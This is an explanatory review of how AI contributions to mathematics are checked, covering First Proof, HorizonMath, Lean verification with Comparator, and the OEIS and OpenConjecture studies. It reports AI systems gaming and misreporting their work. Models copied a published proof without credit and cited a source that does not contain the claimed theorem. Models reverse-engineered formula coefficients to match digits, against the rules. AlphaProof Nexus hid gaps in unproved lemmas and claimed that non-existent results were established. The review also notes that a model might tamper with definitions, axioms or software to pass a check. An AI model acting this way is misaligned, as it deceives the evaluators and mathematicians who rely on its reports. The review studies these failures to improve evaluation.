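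Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it highly plausible that people had already found even the remaining solutions but had not bothered to publish them. By November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credited the study with solving four open problems, not five.

Human mathematicians rarely publish a solution that turns out to be decades old. Feng and colleagues suggest that so many of these solutions were duplicates because they were so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. A system that tries 700 problems will succeed first on the easiest ones, which are also the ones somebody is most likely to have solved in passing. If that is right, the risk of duplication should be smaller for a famous conjecture, whose specialists would know of a solution, than for an obscure one. Feng and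 colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work from its training data without credit. Formal verification doesn't help with this, since a copied proof compiles as well as an original one.

Tao's public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems lists literature searches separately from solutions that AI tools generated. It also separates generated solutions for which a later search found an earlier or comparable result from those for which none has been found, so an entry can be reclassified if someone finds an old paper. Scientific American, citing the wiki, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature search.

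However, the wiki can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people choose which problems to try and which attempts to report. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes the wiki as an observational register of mixed activity, and counts problems separately from records because the two counts can differ.

### First Proof's unpublished questions

The alternative is to use questions whose answers exist but have never been public. First Proof's organisers, all research mathematicians, started with ten of these in February 2026. They posted the answers in encrypted form (*First Proof*, 2026) and let anyone try the questions for a week, without supervising or grading the attempts. The second batch, in June, was a proper benchmark, which *Nature* called the first test to combine research-level questions, answers absent from the training data and formal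 grading by mathematicians.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each contributor supplied a question from their own research, with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and agreed not to discuss it with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. In April the questions were tried on several public models under those conditions. The organisers dropped one question because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another, at its author's request, because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten remaining questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not included in the trial because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention.

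The organisers then ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten questions, with no human help. A technical fault left one harness without an answer to one question, so there were 39 submissions. Thirty referees graded them, two or three to each submission, without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

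Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. By the published verdicts, 17 of the 39 submissions passed: six from ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, five each from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, and one from Princeton's harness. On a question about randomly perturbed differential equations, ProofCouncil's proof used a different approach from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The human proof had taken four to five weeks. There was no published solution for ProofCouncil to retrieve, so its proof is good evidence that it could do original work.

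### Borrowed proofs and invented sources

Even when an answer is unpublished, closely related results can be in the training data. One First Proof question came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently settled an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For his question, he replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of triangles that can stretch in certain ways, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years.

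Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil's answer followed his paper line by line in places and used its terms and even its edge labels, B, T, D and H, without citing it. The Los Angeles harness cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, presumably Schwartz, wrote, "It is pretty shocking that mine is not". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did cite the paper, but only as background to a different part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted work like this would have been accused of plagiarism.

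All three answers passed. The organisers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure correctness. But these passes show that the systems could recognise a relevant proof and translate it, which Schwartz's estimate suggests is far easier than devising one.

Other submissions cited sources for things those sources do not contain. Asked to prove a statement in geometry by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced it in a few lines from an essentially equivalent theorem, which it wrongly attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. By contrast, ProofCouncil's passing answer to a question in probability overlooked a published theorem that would have covered a whole range of cases at once, because it missed a link to a known conjecture about sums.

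First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition in the October round, the third. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven questions correctly, but First Proof found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on the same model, had seven solutions with adequate citations. Both systems ran with web search on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so lack of access doesn't explain the inadequate citations.

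### Ten questions, graded by hand

With ten questions, each is worth ten percentage points, so luck matters. ProofCouncil submitted no answer to one question in the second batch because of errors in OpenAI's interface, and the organisers thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have passed. In October they described its nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June, but the June verdicts show six passes and a blank. Comparing batches is also risky because the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from eight pages to twelve, and wrong answers began to lose points, which made submitting nothing better than submitting a wrong answer. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it has not run long enough to extrapolate from.

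The grading depends on judgement too. To separate minor from major revisions, referees had to decide whether they would trust a specialist's repair of a gap without checking it. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called this threshold "somewhat murky", and gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the 39 submissions into a test for automatic proof checkers, but kept only those on which the referees agreed. In response to this problem, the organisers imitate a mathematics journal by assigning several independent experts to each submission, and they publish every referee report so that others can disagree with the verdict.

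First Proof's biggest burden is repeating the work for each batch, because later models can learn its answers once they are published. Each batch therefore needs new unpublished proofs and another meeting of about thirty referees. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The organisers could save effort by letting companies test their own models, as they did in February. They decided to run every test themselves because otherwise they could not be sure what prompts were used or that no human had helped. They also restrict entry to models that the public can use, because they want to inform the public. The fourth batch is due in the first half of January 2027.

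## Checking bounds and formulas by computer

First Proof needed thirty referees to grade 39 proofs, but a program can often grade a formula or an explicit object in seconds. HorizonMath, the benchmark that includes the puzzle with seven rulers, relies on such programs. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to compile a long list of problems from research papers and textbooks, which experts then cut to 113. Ten of these have known solutions and are used for calibration, while the other 103 were unsolved when they were added.

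### From Python function to verdict

A model answers each problem by writing a Python function that returns either a formula or an object such as a list of points. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, then checks the code for forbidden operations. This check matters most when the problem asks for an exact formula. The formula must be a finite expression made of rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as π and e, elementary functions, and the special functions in mpmath, a Python library that calculates to any chosen number of digits. Code that integrates numerically, adds up a long series, searches for a root or contains the digits of the answer breaks the rules, because it produces the number without giving an exact expression.

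An answer that passes goes to one of three tests, depending on the problem. A formula must match a reference value to 20 digits, or to fewer if the reference is reliable to fewer. For a bound, the program checks that the submitted object is valid, calculates its score and compares this with the published record. Any improvement passes, however small. If the question is whether an object exists, as with the three Latin squares of order 10, the program only checks that the submitted object has every required property. The set had 101 problems in March 2026. In the documentation published with the *HorizonMath* code, Wang, Motwani and colleagues assigned 59 of them to the first test, 33 to the second and nine to the third.

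### A formula for the spinor-norm integral

The constant 1.77425... comes from a 2024 physics paper on the norm of spinors, which are mathematical objects that describe particles such as electrons. The paper gives it only as an integral:

I₀ = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 + √z)/(1 + z)³ · (2E(z) − (1 − z)K(z)) dz

Here K and E are the complete elliptic integrals, two standard functions that also give the period of a pendulum and the perimeter of an ellipse. GPT-5.4 Pro returned

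I₀ = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The two sides agree to 140 digits.

If a model could choose among a trillion formulas of similar length, the chance that any of the wrong ones would match 140 digits by luck would be about 1 in 10¹²⁸. The formula also contains only small, simple numbers, which leaves little room for fitting it to the digits.

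But wrong formulas can match many digits for reasons other than luck. The expression ln(640320³ + 744)/√163 agrees with π to 30 decimal places and then differs. Number theory explains why it comes so close, yet it would pass the 20-digit test as an exact value of π. Wang and colleagues therefore call a formula that passes the test a strong conjecture until somebody proves it.

For I₀ they also print a derivation, which settles the matter. It has three steps.

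1. A classical identity, Landen's transformation, replaces 2E(t²) − (1 − t²)K(t²) by (1 + t)E(4t/(1 + t)²). After two changes of variable, the integral becomes (8√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − x²)/(1 + x²)³ · E(1 − x²) dx.
2. Integration by parts exchanges E for K and leaves (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ (1 − 3x²)/(1 + x²)³ · K(1 − x²) dx. The fraction in front of K is half the second derivative of k/(k² + x²) with respect to k, taken at k = 1.
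3. The integral of k/(k² + x²) · K(1 − x²) from 0 to 1 has a known value, π/(2√(1 + k²)) · K(1/(1 + k²)). Differentiating this twice and setting k = 1 gives I₀ = 2E(1/2) − K(1/2)/2.

The values of K and E at 1/2 have long been known, and substituting them gives the model's formula. Anyone with a table of elliptic integrals can check these steps, so the numerical test is no longer needed for this problem.

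### Formulas that fit the digits

To discourage models from fitting formulas to the answer, the prompts show at most five significant figures of the target. This does little to stop a system that can run code, because the prompt also defines the constant. The system can calculate as many digits as it needs, then adjust a formula's coefficients until the formula matches. Each extra digit in a coefficient adds roughly one digit of agreement. One rejected answer contained the coefficients 11/146 and 1/1813961.

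Wang and colleagues count the answers that matched numerically but broke the rules. The table lists these counts beside the number of problems each model solved, and the last column gives the sum of the two.

| Model | Calibration problems solved (of 10) | Unsolved problems solved (of 103) | Matched but broke the rules | Score | Score without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 | 12% | 26% |
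| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 | 9% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 | 7% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | not given | 3% | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1% | 4% |

Without the compliance check, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, would have appeared to solve more than half of a benchmark set of mostly unsolved problems. The model that ranks first with the check would have ranked third. Scores based only on numerical agreement are close to meaningless for problems of this kind.

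The figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high. One of the rejected answers concerns Watson's integral in four dimensions, which describes how often a random walk on a four-dimensional grid returns to its starting point. The answer was a hypergeometric function value plus π/104, and the judge rejected it because the 104 looked arbitrary. The sum is 0.30986672, but the integral is 0.30986678. Wang and colleagues list this answer as having passed the first numerical screen, so that screen must have been looser than 20 digits. The stricter test would have stopped some of the 147 rejected answers even without the judge.

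The judge is itself a language model, and its rubric leaves a lot to interpretation. The rubric allows a hypergeometric function that transforms the problem but forbids one that only restates the series in the question. It also forbids coefficients that look "reverse-engineered", although a conjecture with small integers is fine. Wang and colleagues call the approach extremely robust because the judge flagged every unacceptable solution and an expert confirmed the one new formula it let through. That passage seems to predate their latest results, which include four new formulas, and it covers only wrong answers that the judge might have accepted. To find out how many good answers the judge rejected, experts would have to reread a sample of the 147, which Wang and colleagues don't report doing. They concede elsewhere that the judge may sometimes reject valid solutions of an unusual form.

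GPT-5.6 Sol Max found all six solutions to previously unsolved problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro found three of them. Four are formulas: one for I₀, one for the integral of the fifth power of the Airy function, and two for the quality factors of spherical antennas. The other two are better bounds, one for a problem about overlapping thin triangles and one for Ramsey numbers. Wang and colleagues say that experts in the relevant fields verified all six, but their appendix prints only the formula for I₀ and the two bounds.

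### Exact checks with whole numbers

None of these doubts apply to the puzzle with seven rulers, which specialists call a difference triangle set. The program checks that no two of the 105 distances are equal and finds the length of the longest ruler, called the scope. Computers handle whole numbers of this size exactly, so there is no rounding and no tolerance to set. A set that passes with a scope of 111 therefore proves a better bound than 112.

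Such a set would have to use 105 of the 111 possible distances, leaving only six unused. None of the nine models found one.

Even an exact check proves only what its author programmed it to check. If the program did not count the rulers, a set of six would pass, although finding six is an easier problem. A sample in HorizonMath's documentation from March 2026 shows how such a mistake can produce a false record. The task is to find a small set B of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n − 1. The score is |B|²/n, where |B| is the size of the set, and lower is better. The sample answer is the set 0, 1, 2, 6, 9, whose differences cover 1 to 9, so n = 10 and the score is 25/10 = 2.5. The printed output shows this as a 5.27% improvement on the best known value, 2.639.

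An assessor should be suspicious when five small numbers break a record. The set in the sample is valid and the arithmetic is exact, but the comparison with 2.639 is wrong because that published value describes what is achievable as n grows. For large n, it makes no difference whether we divide by n or n − 1. For n = 10 it decides the outcome, because 25/10 is 2.5, which beats the record, and 25/9 is 2.78, which is worse than the record. By the documented formula, the set 0, 1 scores even better, with 4/2 = 2.

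### The Ramsey bound below 3.7992

The most striking of the six claims has a similar fault that is harder to see. The Ramsey number R(k, ℓ) is the smallest N such that, however the lines joining every pair of N points are coloured red or blue, some k points have only red lines between them or some ℓ points have only blue lines between them. For large k, the diagonal number R(k, k) lies between roughly 2^(k/2) and 4^k. In 2023 Campos, Griffiths, Morris and Sahasrabudhe lowered the base of the upper bound slightly below 4, the first such improvement since 1935. *Optimizing the CGMS upper bound on Ramsey numbers* (Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei, 2024) then lowered it to 3.8, or 3.7992 to four decimal places.

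In March 2026 the *HorizonMath* project page announced that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 3.7296. The revised paper puts the model's bound at 3.6961. The model did not write a proof. It chose the ingredients for a theorem by Gupta and colleagues, which turns any suitable choice into a bound. The main ingredient is a function F(λ), where λ is the ratio ℓ/k, and the resulting base is e^F(1). Two helper functions, M and Y, have values between 0 and 1, and a fourth function, X, follows from F and M. The theorem gives the bound if three conditions hold at every λ:

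1. F and its slope are positive.
2. The pair (X, Y) is admissible.
3. F(λ) is greater than −½(log X + λ log M + λ log Y).

Under the third condition, a Y close to 1 allows a smaller F and so a better bound, but the second condition limits how large Y can be. *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* (Lu and Sichen Wang, 2026) defines a pair (x, y) as admissible if R(k, ℓ) ≤ (1/x)^k · (1/y)^ℓ whenever k + ℓ is large enough. The inequality has to hold whether ℓ is smaller or larger than k.

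HorizonMath's program tests a pair (x, y) against known upper bounds, but only for ℓ up to k. Since R(k, ℓ) = R(ℓ, k), testing the swapped pair (y, x) covers the other half. A correct check would therefore require a pair to pass in both orders, but the program accepts a pair that passes in either order, and the prompt given to the model included this rule.

This gap is enough for a false statement to pass. At λ = 1 the printed answer gives X ≈ 0.2275 and Y = 0.9988. If that pair were admissible, R(k, 200k) would be at most about 5.6^k for large k. But a standard argument shows that R(k, 200k) is larger than 7^k. The argument takes 7^k points and colours the line between each pair at random, red with probability 0.02 and blue otherwise.

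- There are at most 7^(k²) groups of k points, and each is entirely red with probability 0.02^(k(k−1)/2). The expected number of red groups is therefore at most 0.99^(k²) times a factor that grows only like 7.1^k, and this tends to 0.
- There are at most 7^(200k²) groups of 200k points. By the same calculation, the expected number of blue ones is at most (7 × 0.98¹⁰⁰)^(200k²), again times a factor that grows much more slowly. Since 7 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.93, this also tends to 0.

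So for large k some colouring contains neither kind of group, and the pair is not admissible. Changing Y would not fix the answer, because for this F the third condition at λ = 1 requires a Y above 0.996, whatever M is. But at the submitted X, the known bounds supplied with the problem justify a Y of at most about 0.81.

The problem statement is more at fault than the model, which met the conditions it was given. But the answer does not prove a bound of 3.6961, so GPT-5.4 Pro's count of new results falls from three to two. GPT-5.6 Sol Max's answer to the same problem went through the same faulty test. Unless that answer passes in both orders, the model's total is 12 of 113, including five previously unsolved problems.

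The baseline was still correct. When Lu and Wang announced a better bound in September 2026, they named the result of Gupta and colleagues as the previous best, and they do not cite HorizonMath. Their own base is 3.69507, slightly lower than the 3.6961 that GPT-5.4 Pro's answer was supposed to prove, so the model's number is a true upper bound even though its proof was not valid. Lu and Wang also show that, from the same starting bound, no finite number of repetitions of their method can bring the base below about 3.689.

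### Rounding, tolerances and intervals

Most numbers in a computer are approximations. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a program that requires the sum to be at most 0.3 will reject a valid answer. Programmers usually allow for this with a tolerance. Suppose a problem asks for points at least 1 apart in the smallest possible circle, and the program accepts any distance above 0.999999999. Shrinking the record arrangement by half a billionth produces a smaller circle that passes, and it will be counted as a new record if the test accepts any strict improvement. An improvement of several percent, such as HorizonMath reports for the thin triangles, is far too large to be explained by the tolerance, but many records in such tables differ only in the fifth or sixth digit.

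If all the numbers in the answer are fractions, the program can remove any doubt about rounding by calculating with them exactly. For logarithms, exponentials and other quantities that have no exact finite form, it can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that certainly contains it and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up at every step.

Lu and Wang calculate logarithms this way, with a series simple enough to try by hand. For ln 2, the first three terms add up to 2(1/3 + 1/81 + 1/1215) = 0.693004..., and the remaining terms add between 0 and 0.000196. So ln 2 lies between 0.693004 and 0.693201, which proves that it is less than 0.6933 even though nobody has calculated it exactly.

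Ramsey bounds need more than this, because the inequalities have to hold for every value in a continuous range. A program that tests a thousand values could miss a failure between two of them. With intervals, it can divide the range into small cells, prove the inequality for a whole cell, and subdivide any cell that remains undecided. The check of Lu and Wang's upper bound uses 1,065,279 cells. They ran it at two levels of precision and confirmed the final figure of 3.69507 by a separate calculation with fractions. *Upper bounds on diagonal Ramsey numbers* (2024), an exposition of the 2023 breakthrough, derives a base of about 3.96 but supports the numerical inequalities with graphs instead of proofs. It states that the argument is not rigorous for this reason. Campos and colleagues had justified every inequality, and accepted a slightly weaker bound to make this simpler.

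Interval arithmetic is more likely to reject a true inequality than to accept a false one, because the program cannot confirm an inequality if the intervals grow too wide. HorizonMath's Ramsey checker has this problem when λ is close to 0, so below 0.001 it switches to formulas that can be analysed by hand.

Intervals also cannot prove that two quantities are equal. If a proposed formula is wrong, its interval will separate from that of the reference value at high enough precision, and the program can reject the formula with certainty. If the formula is right, the two intervals will overlap at every precision, so proving it requires a derivation like the one for I₀. Intervals also don't help when the program tests the wrong condition. The Ramsey checker accepted an answer that proves nothing, even though it verified its inequalities over whole subintervals with a positive margin.

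### Correct solutions that a program rejects

If the checking program accepts a wrong answer, people tend to discover the mistake because someone announces the result and others examine it. A correct answer that the program rejects is recorded as a failure, and people have little reason to read it when nearly every attempt on the problem set fails.

On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems from its FrontierMath set of open problems because it could not trust their verifiers to recognise correct solutions. One was to find a surface with unusually many singularities, points where a surface is not smooth, such as the tip of a cone. Epoch AI had already changed that problem's prompt in June because the verifier could not handle one of the approaches (Method C). The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that letting the string pass through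 itself once is enough to undo it.

The knot problem would be hard to grade under any design. A verifier can run a submitted algorithm on knots whose answer is known, but passing a finite number of tests doesn't prove that the algorithm is right for every knot. A correct algorithm may also be too slow to finish within the time limit. Epoch AI does allow verifiers that give strong numerical evidence without a full proof. Its example is factoring large integers faster than is believed possible without a mathematical breakthrough. It tries to tune these verifiers so that a positive result almost certainly means something interesting, and expected some to need further tuning.

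Avoiding false successes is a sensible priority for a benchmark meant to report discoveries, but a verifier tuned to avoid them will tend to reject more correct solutions. Epoch AI looks for both kinds of error by running each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, and by having people and AI models review the code. The known solutions are a limited test because they use methods that mathematicians already have. A solution to an open problem is more likely than most to involve a new method, which may produce an answer in a form that the verifier's author never considered.

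## Formal proofs and the intended question

An evaluator who asks for a proof in Lean does not have to predict what form a solution will take. Any argument passes if every step follows, and a false conjecture is a fair task too, because the model can prove its negation. But somebody first has to write the question in Lean, and a small mistake in that translation can make a hard problem trivial.

### What Lean certifies

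Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. It accepts a theorem only if each step of the proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Lean has three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean then treats as an extra axiom.

Language models leave such gaps where a reader of ordinary prose might miss them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) examined failed attempts by AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's agent for writing Lean proofs. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other attempts, it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was an established result, but no such result existed.

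A file that compiles on the model's own machine is still weak evidence, because the model may have changed a definition, added an axiom or altered the software. Epoch AI therefore runs submissions to FrontierMath Erdős through Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The evaluator supplies a trusted file with the theorem and a gap where the proof should be. The model supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox and accepts the submission if it meets three conditions:

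1. The theorem is identical to the trusted one, and so is every definition it depends on.
2. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it has no gaps.
3. Lean's kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator replays it from the beginning.

The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. According to Comparator's page in Lean's package registry, the evaluator must also control or trust everything that the trusted file imports. Developers have fixed at least one exploitable bug in the kernel, but kernel bugs are a much smaller risk than an error in a long proof that people have to read.

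Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, explain that once a proof compiles, someone must still check that the main statement and its definitions capture the intended mathematics. Their system settled a 2014 question in commutative algebra by D. D. Anderson, with a Lean proof that passed Comparator. But Comparator compares two pieces of Lean code, so it can't check whether the statement matches what a mathematician meant.

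### How a formal statement goes wrong

Google DeepMind maintains an open library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations, which are statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

In 252 of these cases, the original text was clear and the mistake came in translation. One contributor tried to define polynomials with only odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, the polynomial 3x + 1 also has coefficients for x², x³ and so on, all equal to 0. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was true because there were none.

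In another 23 cases, the original text relied on an unwritten convention. For example, in a list of problems, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some number from one set and some number from the other must add up to a composite number. Green was asking about large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. That version is false for N = 1, because both sets are then {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

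The other 16 faults were in the source itself. One is in Erdős Problem 728, the factorial question that GPT-5.2 Pro answered in January 2026. The original asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are both larger than εn and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. For any ε below 1, a = b = n is a trivial answer. Both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The corrected version rules this answer out by also requiring a + b to exceed n by less than C′ log n, for any chosen C′ above C.

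It is hard to say how many such errors remain. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements drawn at random from the library's solved problems and supporting results, and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only the remaining three were weaker than intended, so only these could give a model credit for solving an easier problem. The rate could well be higher for open problems, because they have no known proof to write out, and writing out a proof is one of the best ways to discover that a statement is wrong. The maintainers inspect the statement by hand whenever someone reports a result on an open conjecture.

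A statement that people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof is safer than one written to accompany the proof. For its Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI took the library's existing statement and changed only technical details such as names and notation. The official prize problem offers four alternatives, and OpenAI's theorem establishes two of them, both for a fluid under an outside force. This answers the official question, but the theorem does not decide whether a fluid with no outside force can break down in the same way.

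### Nine Erdős results

In early February 2026 the library contained Lean statements of 353 Erdős questions, and Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all of them. The system uses several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write Lean code, revise it in response to error messages, build on one another's partial proofs and pass smaller steps to an older prover, AlphaProof. It resolved nine statements at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, excluding what the team spent on the 344 it failed to resolve.

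After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Even so, the nine statements come from only seven Erdős problems by Adamczewski and Bloom's count, and the results settle these problems to different degrees.

| Erdős problem | What the agent settled | Is the problem settled? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Disproved a weaker claim, due to Tenenbaum | Yes, since this also disproves the stronger claim |
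| 125 | Showed that a certain set of sums has lower density zero | Yes |
| 152 | Proved a property of large Sidon sets, whose pairwise sums are all different | Yes |
| 846 | Constructed an infinite set of points in the plane | Yes |
| 741 | Two parts | Depends on the meaning of "density" in the first part |
| 12 | Two of three parts | No, the third part is open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | No |

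Problem 12 concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. The first part asks whether such a set can always have at least some fixed multiple of √N members up to N. The second asks, in effect, whether it can have more than N^(1−ε) for every positive ε once N is large. The agent proved the two separately, and they count as two of the nine, but the second result implies the first because N^(1−ε) is larger than √N when ε is small.

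Problem 138 is about the van der Waerden numbers W(k). W(k) is the smallest N such that, however we colour the numbers from 1 to N with two colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. The entry contains several candidate questions. The agent proved that the difference between W(k + 1) and W(k) grows without limit, but the main problem remains open.

The difficulty with Problem 741 comes from the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. The share may not approach a single value. For example, numbers with an odd number of binary digits make up about two thirds of the numbers up to 31 but one third of those up to 63, and the share keeps swinging between these two levels as N grows. This set therefore has an upper density of 2/3 and a lower density of 1/3, but no density in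 the exact sense.

The first part of the problem is whether every set A whose sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent first disproved this for exact density. The wording on Bloom's website then changed to upper density, and the agent proved that the split is always possible. The question is still open for lower density, so the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

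Problem 125 had a similar correction, from exact to lower density, but its answer did not change. A set with lower density zero cannot have a positive exact density, so the later theorem also covers the earlier reading.

Tsoukalas and colleagues mark the variants in their table of results and describe the changes to "density", but in their abstract they write that the agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Without the variants, the count is four, or five if one accepts upper density as the right reading.

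### OEIS Open

The same team also tried conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. The researchers asked Gemini to choose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, looking for ones that were interesting but not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. An agent based on Gemini then wrote these in Lean, and 492 remained after technical exclusions. Before attempting a conjecture, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the correct first few terms. This check catches errors in the definition of the sequence, but not in the statement of the conjecture. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 conjectures that a manual review judged to be faithful and new.

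Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 conjectures to general language models with a few simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%) with a limit of $50 per attempt, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100, with the limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 did best, resolving 44%. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off.

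The 147 solutions passed SafeVerify, an older checker with the same purpose as Comparator. When Adamczewski rechecked the submissions with Comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had a defect. It also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources, bringing the total to 144. Neither program can detect an ordinary misformalization. Tsoukalas and colleagues had reviewed the 44 conjectures that their own agent solved, and Adamczewski did no further review, so nobody had checked the wording of at least 103 of the 147. Since misformalized conjectures are probably easier than the intended ones, the true score is likely somewhat lower.

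Even if every formal statement were faithful, the importance of these conjectures would be uncertain. For 47% of them, the sequence's encyclopedia entry lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Most have probably had little attention from anyone other than their proposers, and some may have been easy all along. The score is still a good way to compare models, and it shows that they can prove many obscure conjectures for a few dollars each. It does not mean that AI can solve 30% of the open problems that mathematicians work on, partly because the selection left out famous ones.

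Some of the disproofs also refute only part of a conjecture. In 2015 Sun considered the ways of writing a number n as π(k(k + 1)) + π(m(m + 1)/2), where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and k and m are positive whole numbers. He conjectured that every n above 2 has at least one such representation, and that only 1, 4 and 6 have exactly one. A model proved that 51,156 also has exactly one, with k = 16 and m = 1,119. The conjecture is therefore false as written, but only because its list of exceptions is incomplete. The result doesn't affect the more interesting claim, that every n above 2 has a representation.

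### 200 conjectures from recent papers

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied how models do on conjectures that nobody has picked for their suitability. They built OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. The June 2026 version held 3,030 conjectures that a language model had labelled as open. Removing papers outside the intended range left 2,261 conjectures, and a second language model rejected 337 of these as not really open. From the papers containing the remaining 1,924, they drew 200 at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate.

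Each conjecture went through up to three passes, with a stronger model each time. It went on to the next pass only if the model had marked it as unresolved. In the first pass, the model received the full paper and could search the web. In later passes, the model received the conjecture, some extracted context and the earlier attempts, but could not search the web.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share answered |
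|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 63% |

The stronger models worked only on the conjectures that the earlier models had failed to settle, so the falling shares don't mean that the stronger models did worse. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass.

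None of these answers is a Lean proof, so their correctness is in doubt as well as their relevance. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer reviewed it, and about 105 of the 125 answers (84%) passed. Such a reviewer may repeat the solver's mistakes, and no expert checked the mathematics. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of newly solved problems. Later preprints had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved, so those were no longer open.

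The models also rated how original the upheld counterexamples were. In the first two passes, they classed about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples on a specialist's standard list of things to try, and the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, they classed five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known examples. These ratings also come from language models, but they agree with what Jenne and colleagues noticed when they read the answers themselves.

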